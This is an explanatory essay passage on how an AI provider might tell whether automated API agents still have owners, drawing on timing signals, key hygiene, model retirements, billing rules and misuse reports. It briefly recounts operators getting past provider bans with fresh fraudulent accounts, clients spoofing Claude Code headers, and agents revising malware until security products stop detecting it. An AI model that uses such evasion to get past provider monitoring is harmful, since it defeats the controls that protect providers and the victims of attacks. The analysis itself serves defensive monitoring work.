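The provider can learn more by comparing successive runs. If the agent producing the nightly sales report has no memory of earlier runs, it will probably keep failing in much the same way until somebody changes something, so its recovery is evidence of a person. Recovery is weaker evidence if the agent saves notes between runs, because it could then find a way around the problem by itself.

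### Highly automated operations with people in charge

Several cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) involved active operators, though each had at least one feature that might suggest nobody was there. A provider that treated automated, repetitive traffic as ownerless could therefore be badly wrong. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often this happens.

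A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect public documents and social media posts. These agents had no human in the loop, and some of the group's other research also continued while its members were away. But the members developed the software, used what it produced and took over some operations themselves. The scheduled agents therefore still had people behind them, much as the sales report did while the analyst worked there.

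Repeated text was just as misleading in the influence campaigns that Anthropic uncovered. Some operators reused files of political instructions almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In several campaigns, Claude worked as a writer or sub-editor in a process that human editors supervised, and the near-identical prompts came from organisations with a house style.

Adaptation can mislead in the opposite direction. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used agents to check whether security products detected its software and to revise it until they no longer did. The group's members stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. A provider that took each revision as a sign of human attention would have greatly overestimated how much the group was doing by hand.

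The largest case involved distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba copied Claude's abilities without permission. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The operators' software added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning.

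At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. If the accounts shared the work equally, each made about 850 exchanges a day, or one about every 100 seconds. That is close to the pace at which people replied in the conversations that Xiang and colleagues studied, so the average gap would look human, though no person keeps up that pace for 24 hours. Hourly entropy might expose an account that ran all day, but the operators could avoid this by running each account for only nine hours a day.

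How the operators reacted to being blocked was better evidence that someone was in charge. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The forgotten sales report would have stopped. Software can switch accounts automatically, as another group's did using stolen keys, but somebody still has to arrange a supply of accounts, so an operation that keeps finding new ones after repeated bans almost certainly has someone in charge.

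In another distillation case, one company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The variety of the prompts would have been poor evidence of human involvement, because a program can produce 12,000 variations as easily as 12,000 copies. The decision to expand the campaign is a likelier sign of human judgment, and it came between the bursts of traffic.

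### Borrowed rhythm

An agent that responds to people takes on their daily rhythm, whether or not anyone owns it. Customers of the failed furniture shop write to its support bot during lunch breaks and after work, and rarely at 4 a.m. If their messages are spread evenly over twelve hours, the account's entropy is 3.58 bits. The gaps between messages are irregular, no two days match minute by minute, and traffic rises at weekends, when customers have more time to write. The account looks human by all three measures because customers are using it, though none of them is the owner.

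An agent's traffic can follow human schedules even when nobody is chatting with it. An agent that sorts incoming email is busiest during the senders' office hours, and one that investigates failed software tests is busiest when programmers are changing code. If the company that set up the email agent forgot about it, its traffic would still rise during working hours and fall on weekends because suppliers would keep sending email.

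In two weeks of April 2026, a network of fake dating apps that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 used more than 4,700 AI personas to exchange messages with at least 25,000 people. The operators were based in China but targeted users in the United States. Anthropic gives no hourly figures, but the automated replies probably followed the users' evenings more closely than the operators' working day. If the operators had abandoned the network, the personas could have kept replying at the same hours for as long as the servers and accounts lasted.

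Companies that secretly resell or forward requests can make an account's timing look even more human. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the accounts shared the requests equally, each sent between five and six a day. Such an account would look like an occasional user who asks varied questions during waking hours. The people who asked the questions thought they were using Kimi and didn't know the accounts existed.

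A provider can partly distinguish an owner's activity from customers' activity by looking at when an agent is changed instead of when it sends requests. Suppose the furniture shop's bot answered 200 messages a day, and somebody edited its standing instructions 14 times in a year, always on a weekday between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. The edits follow the shop's working hours, while the messages depend on when customers write. If the shop closes for good, customers may keep writing for months, but the edits will stop. To notice this, the provider needs to know how often the shop used to make edits. At only 14 a year, a two-month gap would not be unusual.

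## What the absence of interactive sessions shows

People who look after an agent often use the provider's models themselves. An analyst whose sales report runs automatically each night might also ask Claude to reword an email or explain a spreadsheet formula. If her conversations stop and the report continues, she may have left. But many API customers never use a provider's chat window. Anthropic also had trouble separating use by people from use by programs when it tried to charge differently for them in 2026.

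### Interactive and programmatic use

In an interactive session, a person can type to the model through a chat window, terminal or console. Signing in to the console only to change a key or a payment card does not count as a session. In programmatic use, another program calls the model, for example through a software development kit (SDK), which is a package of ready-made code, or with a command that does one job and exits.

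Claude Code can run with or without an interactive session. By default, it opens a session that waits for the programmer's next message. If she adds `-p` and an instruction to the command, Claude Code carries out the instruction, prints the result and exits. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* calls this non-interactive mode and suggests using it in scripts, for example to check every code change for typos. Because there may be nobody to ask for permission, the script lists the tools the agent may use, and the run can abort if the agent tries another.

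People can also hold a conversation in non-interactive mode. In one of Anthropic's examples, the first command starts a code review, and two more continue the conversation, one to focus on the database queries and one to get a summary. A programmer might type each command after reading the previous answer, or a script might send all three.

An interactive session requires only that somebody could type, so a programmer can leave one open on a laptop and go on holiday while Claude Code repeats a task.

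The label also depends on who runs the chat window. The furniture shop's customers type into one, but the shop's bot forwards their messages using an API key, so the provider sees only programmatic use.

### Credentials, headers and telemetry

The credential in each request is the simplest clue. Claude Code can use an API key or an OAuth token, which an app receives after someone signs in to an account. Anthropic intends OAuth for subscribers using its own apps and tells developers who build products to use API keys. It forbids those developers from sending their users' requests through anyone's individual subscription. An OAuth token should therefore identify one subscriber, while a single API key may carry requests from thousands of people.

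But the login token shows who signed in, not whether anyone is still there. A nightly script that runs `claude -p` can use the analyst's subscription just as she does. Conversely, a programmer can sign in to an interactive session with an API account and pay per token of text processed.

Credentials may become more informative. Anthropic recommends that scripts use a "bare" mode, which ignores subscription sign-ins and requires an API key, and it plans to make this mode the default for `-p`. Scripts that accept the default would then no longer use subscribers' credentials.

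The client name in the headers is a second clue, but clients write their own headers, so another program can send the same ones.

The third clue is telemetry, the reports that a provider's own software sends back, such as Claude Code's tool times. A request labeled as coming from Claude Code but arriving without the usual reports might come from a different program, or from a real copy of Claude Code behind a company gateway, where some of those reports are off by default.

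Unlike the signals a website can collect, none of these clues involves a keystroke.

### Anthropic's attempts to separate the two

Anthropic had a financial reason to make the distinction. Its subscriptions have a flat monthly price with usage limits, while API customers pay for every token. The subscriptions were far cheaper for heavy users, so many people connected other companies' agents to their Claude subscriptions. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, estimated that the same agent work cost roughly 15 to 30 times as much at API prices.

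OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, sent headers that identified it as Claude Code, according to VentureBeat. In January 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks and blocked such tools. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, acknowledged that the company's abuse filters had also banned some users by mistake and said Anthropic was reversing those bans. OpenCode's developers soon offered a $200-a-month plan that reportedly sent requests through an API gateway. If so, the same programmers could keep doing the same work, but Anthropic would now see it as API traffic.

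The next rule concerned outside harnesses, beginning with the autonomous agent OpenClaw. In an email that firloop posted in *Tell HN*, Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would stop covering these harnesses from April 4. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for the extra usage. The rule applied however the harness was used, so it covered both a question someone had just typed into OpenClaw and an automatic heartbeat at 4 a.m.

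Anthropic's detection of outside harnesses also flagged some users of its own client, Claude Code, apparently because a file name alone made it look like a competitor's product. Shihipar, posting as trq_, promised refunds and extra credit to everyone affected by a billing bug. Other commenters linked the bug to the name HERMES.md in a project's version history; Hermes is an agent similar to OpenClaw. One commenter quoted an explanation, apparently from Anthropic, that blamed the detection of outside harnesses and the way Claude Code copies a project's status into the model's instructions.

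On May 13, Anthropic announced a broader division between interactive and programmatic use, to start on June 15. A diagram reproduced by The Decoder listed chat, Claude Code and Claude Cowork as interactive use, which would still count towards a subscription's normal limits. Programmatic use covered the Agent SDK (Anthropic's kit for building agents), `claude -p`, automated jobs on GitHub and outside apps. Subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for programmatic use, charged at full API prices.

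This plan came closer than the earlier rules to separating people from scripts, because it also covered Anthropic's own non-interactive command. It was a partial concession to OpenClaw users. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* describes it as restoring support for outside agents but metering their usage separately.

### What applies now

The June change didn't take effect. On June 15, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) announced that the company had paused it and that "nothing has changed", so the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps would still draw on subscription limits. An October 7 update confirmed this for the Agent SDK and `claude -p` when users sign in with a plan, but didn't mention third-party apps.

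The position of those apps is less clear. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, wrote three weeks after the pause that Claude use through Pi, an outside coding agent, was still billed as extra usage. Pi displayed a warning about this. Perhaps Anthropic treated apps built on its own kit differently from harnesses that replace Claude Code, or perhaps the pause didn't undo the April rule.

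According to Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account*, the company prefers that outside tools use API keys. It may let subscribers who have turned on pay-as-you-go credits connect certain tools to their plans, but it reserves the right to charge that usage to the credits instead of the plan. It still prohibits tools that misrepresent their identity to its servers.

Anthropic can't currently assume that subscription traffic is interactive. One plan may cover both a person's chats and a nightly script, so the company has to use other clues to tell them apart.

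### Load, price and diagnosis

Anthropic's main argument, made in its April email, was that outside harnesses put an "outsized strain" on its systems. In Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." A person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while an agent can make thousands of requests.

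Estimates of OpenClaw's cost vary widely. The Next Web (2026) put a full day of use at $1,000 to $5,000 in API charges. If Zed's ratio is right, a $200 plan covered $3,000 to $6,000 of agent work a month at API prices, so an agent running every day at The Next Web's rate would have hit the plan's limits within a week. A commenter in firloop's thread guessed that an OpenClaw user consumes six to eight times as much as a human subscriber, which seems more consistent with those limits.

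In January, Shihipar gave a different reason, saying that outside harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. This complaint is about telemetry, which Anthropic gets from Claude Code but largely lacks when another company's program fails.

These are sensible reasons for a company to care which program is calling its model, but much weaker reasons to find out whether a person is there. A person who runs ten agents from Claude Code all day may cost the company more than an unattended script that makes three requests a night.

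### Client programs and the people who use them

In firloop's thread, goosejuice argued that the April rule was really about Anthropic subsidising its own tools to keep people on its platform. Subscriptions already had five-hour and weekly limits, and subscribers could reach them just as easily with Claude Code's own `/loop` command, which repeats a task. If load were the problem, goosejuice wrote, Anthropic could adjust those limits instead. Another commenter answered that Anthropic set the limits on the assumption that most people would leave much of their allowance unused, since they sleep and take weekends off, which an autonomous agent doesn't need to do.

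Both arguments have merit, and the second explains why a provider might want to know whether its user sleeps. But a rule against outside harnesses doesn't test for that. A third commenter, zozbot234, suggested a rule that would come closer, counting heavy use around the clock more towards the limit, whether it came from a person or a program. Anthropic could enforce that without identifying the client.

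The May plan counted only Anthropic's own apps as interactive, so its categories could poorly reflect what people were doing. A programmer can work with Claude Code inside Zed's editor, typing requests and watching the changes appear. Zed connects to Claude Code through an open protocol called ACP, so the May plan would have counted her work as programmatic. Zed told its users that they could keep their normal limits by running Claude Code in a terminal inside the same editor, where the plan would have counted the same work with the same model as interactive.

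| What happens | Category under the May plan | Is a person taking part? |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer types in Claude Code's terminal | Interactive | Yes |
| She types the same requests through Zed's ACP connection | Programmatic | Yes |
| She runs `claude -p` by hand and reads each answer | Programmatic | Yes |
| Claude Code repeats a task with `/loop` while she sleeps | Presumably interactive | No |
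| A server runs `claude -p` every night | Programmatic | No |

Even a programmer who starts an ordinary terminal session may do little after that. Anthropic has made auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions, the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max and Team plans (Willison, 2026), so a session can continue for a long time without input from the programmer.

Scripts can also imitate interactive use, because software can operate many programs designed for people. Anthropic can make this harder and ban customers who do it, but an interactive label still doesn't prove that a person is present. In all these cases, Anthropic was identifying the client program. That was roughly what it needed for billing, but it is an unreliable guide to whether anyone is at the keyboard, and an even worse one to whether the agent has an owner.

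### Businesses that never open a chat

An absence of interactive sessions is usually normal on an account that uses only the API. The retailer that employs the analyst may have bought only API access, for its reports. Its staff may chat with another company's model, or use Claude through a cloud service whose traffic Anthropic doesn't see.

Interactive use also tends to decline once an agent works. A developer may spend a week trying out instructions on the console's testing page, then put the finished version into a program and never return to the page. An account with many sessions before launch and none afterwards could therefore belong to a satisfied customer.

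A provider can express the strength of such a sign as a ratio:

strength = share of ownerless agents that show the sign ÷ share of owned agents that show it

A ratio of 1 means the sign is useless, because it is equally common in both groups. Nobody has published these shares for API customers, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the accounts of 95 per cent of ownerless agents and 80 per cent of owned ones have no interactive sessions over three months. The ratio is about 1.2, so the provider learns almost nothing from the absence of sessions.

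Some accounts have interactive sessions every week for a year after the agent's launch. Suppose that, among these accounts, the sessions stop for three months in 80 per cent of cases where the agent has lost its owner and in 4 per cent of cases where it hasn't. In the other 20 per cent of ownerless cases, colleagues who don't know about the agent keep chatting. A stop is then 20 times as likely when the agent has lost its owner, so it can be useful evidence even though a constant absence of sessions isn't. But if ownerless agents are rare enough, most of the agents on accounts where sessions stop will still have owners.

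### When a stop is informative

An end to interactive sessions is most informative when the person who held them also set up the agent. If that person is an analyst at a retailer with forty subscribers, the retailer's total number of interactive sessions barely changes when she leaves, so the provider would have to compare her own sessions with her agent's traffic. If the agent uses a company API key and she chats through a personal subscription, the provider may not know that the two are connected.

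Since October, Anthropic has had a new way to connect some subscriptions to API organisations, through the monthly API credits it gives Max, Ultra and Team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, subscribers claim the credits by linking their plan to one API organisation, and each organisation can receive credits from only one plan. The credits don't cover interactive Claude Code. Anthropic could therefore compare a subscriber's sessions on the plan with the programmatic use that the credits pay for. Nothing in the scheme suggests that it does so, and using the link this way would raise the same privacy questions as other new uses of personal data.

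Suppose a freelance translator has a plan with $100 of monthly credits. He chats with Claude most working days and has built an agent that checks his glossaries every night for $3 a run. If he dies, the chats stop, but the agent uses only about $90 of credits a month, so it can run for as long as his bank keeps paying for the subscription, even if he never added a card to the API account. Two months without a chat, while the agent still runs every night, would be a good reason to write to him.

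The credits can also be misleading. If each nightly run cost $5, a month's credit would last 20 nights. With no other credit on the account, the agent's requests would then fail until the next payment, when it would start working again without anyone's help. A provider could mistake this monthly recovery for a sign of human attention.

The link is less useful for teams because it connects the agent to the team, but not to the colleague who built it. A Team plan's owner claims the credits for everyone, and everyone with a key in the API organisation draws on the same balance. If one colleague's sessions stop, the provider can't assume that the agent was hers. If someone else starts asking about the same reports soon afterwards, she has probably handed over the work.

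People also stop using one product because they have moved to another. After the May announcement, some Claude Code users said they were switching to OpenAI's Codex. A programmer who switched might have left an API agent running at Anthropic and monitored it closely. Her interactive sessions in Claude Code would have ended for good, but the agent would still have had an owner.

A provider can allow for this by checking how many other customers stopped at the same time. In the invented example, 4 per cent of the accounts with owned agents stopped within three months. If a price change raised that to 20 per cent, the ratio would drop from 20 to 4. A stop is therefore better evidence in a month with no new rule, outage or rival product than in the weeks after a change like those of 2026.

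## What old keys and neglected accounts show

Most agents need occasional upkeep even if nobody talks to them. A key or payment card expires, or the provider withdraws a model, and somebody has to fix the problem. A provider can see whether anyone does, usually without reading messages. Upkeep is also a better sign of ownership than chatting, since the analyst might never open a chat window but would repair her sales report if it broke.

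### Four measures of neglect

A stale key is an API key that has not been rotated or reviewed for a long time, whether or not a program still uses it. Rotating a key means replacing it and disabling the old one, so that any stolen copy stops working. Anthropic advises administrators to rotate keys periodically and monitor their use.

Suppose the analyst left the retailer a year ago. Four measures of neglect give very different results for her report:

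| Measure | What resets it to zero | Result for the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Key age | Somebody creates a new key | More than a year |
| Time since last use | Any request | Less than a day |
| Time since rotation | The agent switches to another key | More than a year |
| Time since a console visit | Anyone at the retailer signs in | Perhaps a day |

A key's age and the time since rotation are usually the same, because rotation creates a new key. They differ if an agent switches to a key that another program was already using. The provider can look up when it issued a key, but to work out when the agent switched, it has to recognise the same agent's requests under both keys.

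A key's age doesn't prove whether anyone is there. Some companies have software that replaces keys on a schedule, so an agent could lose its owner and still get a new key every month. Many developers put off replacing keys because doing so can break a working program, so an account with an old key isn't necessarily neglected.

Console visits are most informative for small customers. Somebody at the retailer signs in most days for reasons unrelated to the sales report, whereas one person ran the furniture shop's account, and nobody has signed in since the shop closed. But a small business with a working bot and automatic payments has little reason to sign in, and some customers manage their keys entirely through software.

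### Unused keys and busy keys

A three-year-old key that has been unused for two years is a forgotten credential. It is a security risk because a thief might find it in old code, but no agent is running on it. The sales report's key may be just as old, but it was used for three requests last night. This key is the relevant case here because an agent is still acting and may have no one to stop it.

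Time since last use is therefore a misleading way to find ownerless agents. Suppose the retailer disables every key that has gone unused for 90 days. This removes the forgotten credentials but leaves the analyst's key, because her report uses it every night. If an administrator sorted the keys by most recent use, hers would be near the top, alongside the keys for the company's most important systems.

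The key's creator may be a better clue than its age. Anthropic's *List API Keys* describes a record for each key that includes its creator, though this field is empty for some older keys. If the retailer removed the analyst from its Anthropic organisation when she left, Anthropic could see that a removed user's key was still in use. Colleagues will have taken over most such agents, but a list of keys still in use whose creators have left would be much shorter than a list of all old keys.

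### Company agents that no longer run

Figures published in October 2026 by Arrakis Security, which sells security for AI agents, suggest that businesses rarely switch off agents they have stopped using. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44 per cent in 180 days.

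Arrakis measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run. An agent that produces a quarterly report would count as dormant for about a third of the year, even if its owner read every report. The 180-day figure excludes quarterly jobs but would still include annual ones. Arrakis drew the sample from its own customers, who may not be typical. It also benefits commercially if businesses worry about dormant agents. Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026) reproduced the company's press release announcing the findings.

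Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, said that when an agent falls out of use, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". He may be right, but the figures only count idle agents and don't show whether those agents have owners. Dormant agents also send no requests to the model provider. Any ownerless agents still running would be among the 24 per cent that had run recently, so Arrakis's headline figure doesn't show how common they are.

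Dormant agents can start again, however. About a quarter of them had an unsigned webhook, a web address that outsiders could use to start the agent without proving who they were. If a provider sees a key become active after eight months without use, the cause might be an annual job, a returning owner or a stranger who found the address. Of all the agents examined, 19 per cent had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expired.

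A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, found that 82 per cent of enterprises had AI agents they didn't know about. Such an agent may still have an owner. The retailer's security team, for example, may never have heard of the sales report, even when the analyst was reading it every morning.

### Last-used dates, expiry and spending alerts

Providers now give customers more ways to find old keys. OpenAI's *API Keys* lists a creation date and a last-used date for each key in a project. Anthropic's key record has no last-used date, but administrators can work one out from usage reports. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a reporting interface launched on October 29, 2026, breaks down usage by key and by the user or service account behind each request. OpenRouter, a gateway, records a last-used date for each key and lets customers set a spending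 limit.

Expiry is more useful for finding ownerless agents, because somebody has to act to keep an agent running. Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* lets administrators set a maximum lifetime for new keys. With a limit of 90 days and no automatic rotation, the sales report would have stopped within three months of the analyst's departure. But the policy is off by default, and customers have a good reason to leave it off, since a production system also stops if its owner forgets to replace the key. Expiry dates are also optional for Anthropic's keys.

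Spending alerts detect sudden increases, so they would miss the sales report, which costs the same every night. Since August, customers of Claude Managed Agents have been able to cap what a session spends, and a session that reaches its cap pauses until somebody changes or removes it. But when a schedule starts a new session every night, the cap applies to each one separately, so a cheap agent could run for years without reaching it.

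### Model retirement as a test

Providers regularly retire old models, and each retirement incidentally tests whether anyone looks after the agents that use them. Suppose the sales report uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model and recommended a replacement. An owner who read the announcement could have changed the model name in the program. If the report has no owner, it has failed every night since Anthropic retired the model on November 30.

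The provider can see all this in the metadata, because each request specifies a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request to a retired model returns a "not found" error. Customers can download their usage by key and model to find programs they need to update.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and emails customers who are using the model on Anthropic's own API. It has sometimes given more notice, as in January 2025, when it announced that it would retire Claude 2 in six months. OpenAI also emails affected customers. It gave six months' notice for some image models that it scheduled to shut down on December 1, 2026. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, shares one of these emails, which gives three to six months' notice for a larger group of models.

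The test becomes stronger after the retirement date. Suppose that on the day itself, 95 per cent of ownerless agents and 20 per cent of owned ones still request the old model, because some owners missed the email. Such requests are then about five times as common among ownerless agents. A month later, most of those owners will have noticed that something is broken. If 80 per cent of ownerless agents and 2 per cent of owned ones still request the old model, the requests are 40 times as common among ownerless agents. These percentages are invented, but the ratio should rise similarly with real ones.

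By then, the agent can no longer get answers from the model, so the test identifies an ownerless agent only after it has largely stopped working. The program around it may keep running. The furniture shop's bot, for example, might answer every customer with the same error message. A provider could still roughly estimate how common ownerless agents had been by counting the agents that keep calling a month after each retirement.

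The test is also infrequent. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and won't retire it for at least a year. Claude Haiku 3 lasted about two years. If the analyst had moved her report to a new model just before she left, Anthropic might have waited that long for a result.

### How an agent can pass the test without an owner

An agent can keep working after its model is retired, even if its owner does nothing, as long as something else changes the model. The provider might do this through an alias, a short model name that it can point to a newer model. Not every short name works this way. Anthropic retired the undated name for Sonnet 4.5 along with the dated one. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether switching to the short name "gpt-5-mini" would avoid a shutdown, and another user replied that it was only an alias for the dated model.

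Software can also choose the replacement. Since October 1, Anthropic's list of models has shown each model's line, such as Opus, so a program could look up the newest model in the same line and switch to it. Cloud companies sometimes make the change themselves. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of some GPT-4o deployments from March 9, 2026, three weeks before their retirement.

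Intermediaries affect the test in different ways. A gateway's administrator can redirect an old model name to a new one for hundreds of developers at once, without knowing which agents use it. By contrast, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users of its automation service that their workflows would fail unless they replaced the retiring models themselves. DigitalOcean sends its own retirement notices and returns its own errors once a model is retired. If it doesn't forward the failed requests, Anthropic would see only that the traffic had stopped.

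An agent that can edit its own settings might change the model name too. It would normally have to do so before the retirement date, because afterwards it has no working model to work out the fix. An agent that sorts its owner's email could see the retirement notice in time. A harness with a backup model could recover after the date.

Changing the model name isn't always enough. Newer Claude models reject some settings that older ones accepted, including "temperature", which controls how varied the output is. If the analyst's program sets a temperature, an automatic switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 could replace one error with another. If an agent changes models and its rejected settings are then corrected, it is more likely to have a person behind it, though a coding agent could also make the correction.

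### Cards, invoices and unread notices

A payment card's expiry date provides a similar test, but of the account rather than the agent. At the retailer, the finance department would replace the card without knowing that the sales report exists. Card networks can also send merchants a customer's new card details automatically, so payments may continue without anyone doing anything. Some customers don't pay by card. Change Radar lists bank transfers and invoices among the ways to pay for Claude, and a finance department may pay an invoice every month without asking which agents it covers.

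Failed payments are more informative on a small account. Suppose the furniture shop has $20 of credit left when its automatic top-up fails, and the bot uses 20 cents a day, so it can run for another 100 days. During that time, the provider can see that the bot is still working, the payment failed and nobody has replaced the card. The owner might be short of money or planning to let the service end, but an owner who needed the bot would probably fix the payment before the credit ran out.

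Providers already email customers about failed payments and model retirements, and what happens to those emails can be evidence too. If the analyst's mailbox no longer exists, the email may bounce. That suggests she has left, but someone else may have taken over her report. A delivered email that appears unopened is weaker evidence, because many email programs block the images that senders use to detect opening. Others load the images automatically, which can make an unread message look opened.

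A notice may also have gone to the wrong person. An administrator could read an email about Sonnet 4.5 without knowing that the sales report uses it. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check retirement dates themselves instead of relying on an email, so those who don't respond may simply never have received one.

### The theft that METR didn't notice

Even an attentive, expert owner can miss a large problem. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, described how an attacker used one of its API keys for three weeks. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server also hosted a web app, written largely by AI and protected by a Google login. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login and left the system open to the internet for several days.

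METR suspects the attacker found the server by searching public lists of new websites for names related to language models or agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key and set up a way to get back into the server. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $30,000 a day. The model developer, which METR doesn't name, had given METR the credits for free.

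METR gave three reasons for not noticing:

1. Its staff were used to heavy usage and to strange errors. Large tests of unreleased models often produced errors about exceeding usage limits, many of them spurious.
2. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding those limits.
3. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill or budget stopped the spending, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on this kind of key.

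METR eventually realised that the increase wasn't part of a test, traced it to the researcher's server and told the developer. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and begun monitoring for unusual key use.

A provider that treated three weeks of ignored errors as a sign of an absent owner would have been wrong about METR, whose researchers were using the models throughout. Few customers understand agents better. The earlier calculation about repeated errors was based on an owner having some chance of noticing the problem each day. At METR that chance was very low because errors were routine, the dashboard hid some of them from some users, and no bill arrived.

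A bill can make a theft much harder to miss. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes a three-person team in Mexico that usually paid $180 a month. After its key was compromised in February, two days of use ran up $82,000 in charges. A provider should therefore treat silence from a customer on free credits as weaker evidence than silence from a paying customer.

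### Another stolen key

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes another key that an attacker used for roughly three weeks. Anthropic links the attacker to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. The group's suspected affiliates searched for credentials on a large scale, and one downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned their code for secrets.

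The affiliates stole AI keys during several break-ins. The attacker used one of these keys to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity service and continue attacking a nonprofit organisation. The similar duration doesn't show that this was METR's key. Anthropic doesn't name the key's owner. It says the affiliates took AI keys from their targets' software vendors, whereas METR's key came from a researcher's own server.

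Criminals have also begun to sell tools that run on stolen keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one called MONST3R-AI, which the security company Bitsight found on a criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a budget and gives the agent a list of targets. A buyer who sets a low budget could avoid triggering a spending alert.

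Customers can make a stolen key harder to use. Since November 5, Anthropic has let them list the network addresses that may use their keys, and its covered services refuse requests from other addresses. Without such a list, a thief who used the sales report's key every afternoon could make it look as if the report still had an owner.

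## Combining the signals when most automation is legitimate

The forgotten sales report has an old key, runs at the same minute every night and has no conversations alongside it. The same is true of many reports that somebody reads every morning. A provider could still combine several weak signs into a stronger one, but the accuracy of the combined sign would depend heavily on how many unattended agents still have an owner, because the provider would most often mistake those agents for ownerless ones.

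### How much API use is automated

Anthropic tracks automated use in its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. In September 2025, it found automation patterns in 77 per cent of business API use and about 50 per cent of use on Claude.ai, its chat service. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) put the API figure at about three-quarters, based on a million requests and replies from one week of November 2025. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the share had "decreased sharply" by February.

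None of these figures measures how many pipelines run unattended. Anthropic's automation category covers directive use, where someone gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, where the user hands over the task but comments on the results. A person's request to translate a pasted paragraph into French therefore counts as automated use, and so does a request from the analyst's scheduler. Claude also classified each API request on its own, without seeing what a person wrote next. That helps explain how three-quarters of requests can look automated when a separate Anthropic study found a human involved in up to 73 per cent of tool calls.

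The fall in February probably reflects a change in the mix of traffic rather than a decline in pipelines. By then Claude Code made up a large share of the sampled API requests, and it splits each job into many small calls, often with a programmer at the keyboard. Meanwhile, two kinds of automated work had at least doubled their share in three months: sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, and trading, such as monitoring markets and positions. Office and administrative tasks had already risen by three percentage points between August and November, to 13 per cent of API use. Anthropic took that as a sign that businesses were automating routine work such as email and invoices.

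In the year of traffic that Nixon and colleagues published, streaming calls, which deliver a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, became less common relative to calls that return the whole reply at once. A person waiting at a screen benefits from seeing the first words early, while a program usually needs the complete answer before it can act. The shift may be another sign of growing automated use, although a developer might also turn streaming off for other reasons.

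People who do take part are sending fewer messages, at least in some kinds of work. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that among sessions that produced a blog post or article, the median chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. In a session like the latter, a provider would see one human message followed by a long stretch of machine work, much as it would in a scheduled job.

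Owners may also read less of what their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their Claude agents wrote would have taken half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic, but its staff show that an owner can care about an agent without reading most of its output.

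### Products designed to run without anyone

Providers sell several services for work that nobody watches. OpenAI offers a Batch API for large jobs that don't need an immediate answer, with higher usage limits and lower costs. OpenAI's background mode suits single tasks that take several minutes. The customer's program starts the task and can check back periodically until the answer is ready.

Batch work is easy to recognise. Hidayetoglu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) at Snowflake, a data company, observed in *Shift Parallelism* that interactive requests usually arrived one or a few at a time, while batch requests arrived in thousands or millions, as when a customer has a model judge the mood of every review in a database. But they counted any work that needs a fast reply as "interactive", including agents as well as chatbots. A provider that sorts its traffic this way to manage its servers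 therefore couldn't use the "interactive" label to tell whether a person is present.

Scheduled agents are harder to tell from abandoned ones. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced on April 14 that customers could configure a job once and have it run hourly, nightly or weekly, or whenever an event occurred. Developers were already doing this, but had to manage the schedulers and servers themselves. According to *Automate work with routines*, the jobs run on Anthropic's cloud and continue when the customer's laptop is closed.

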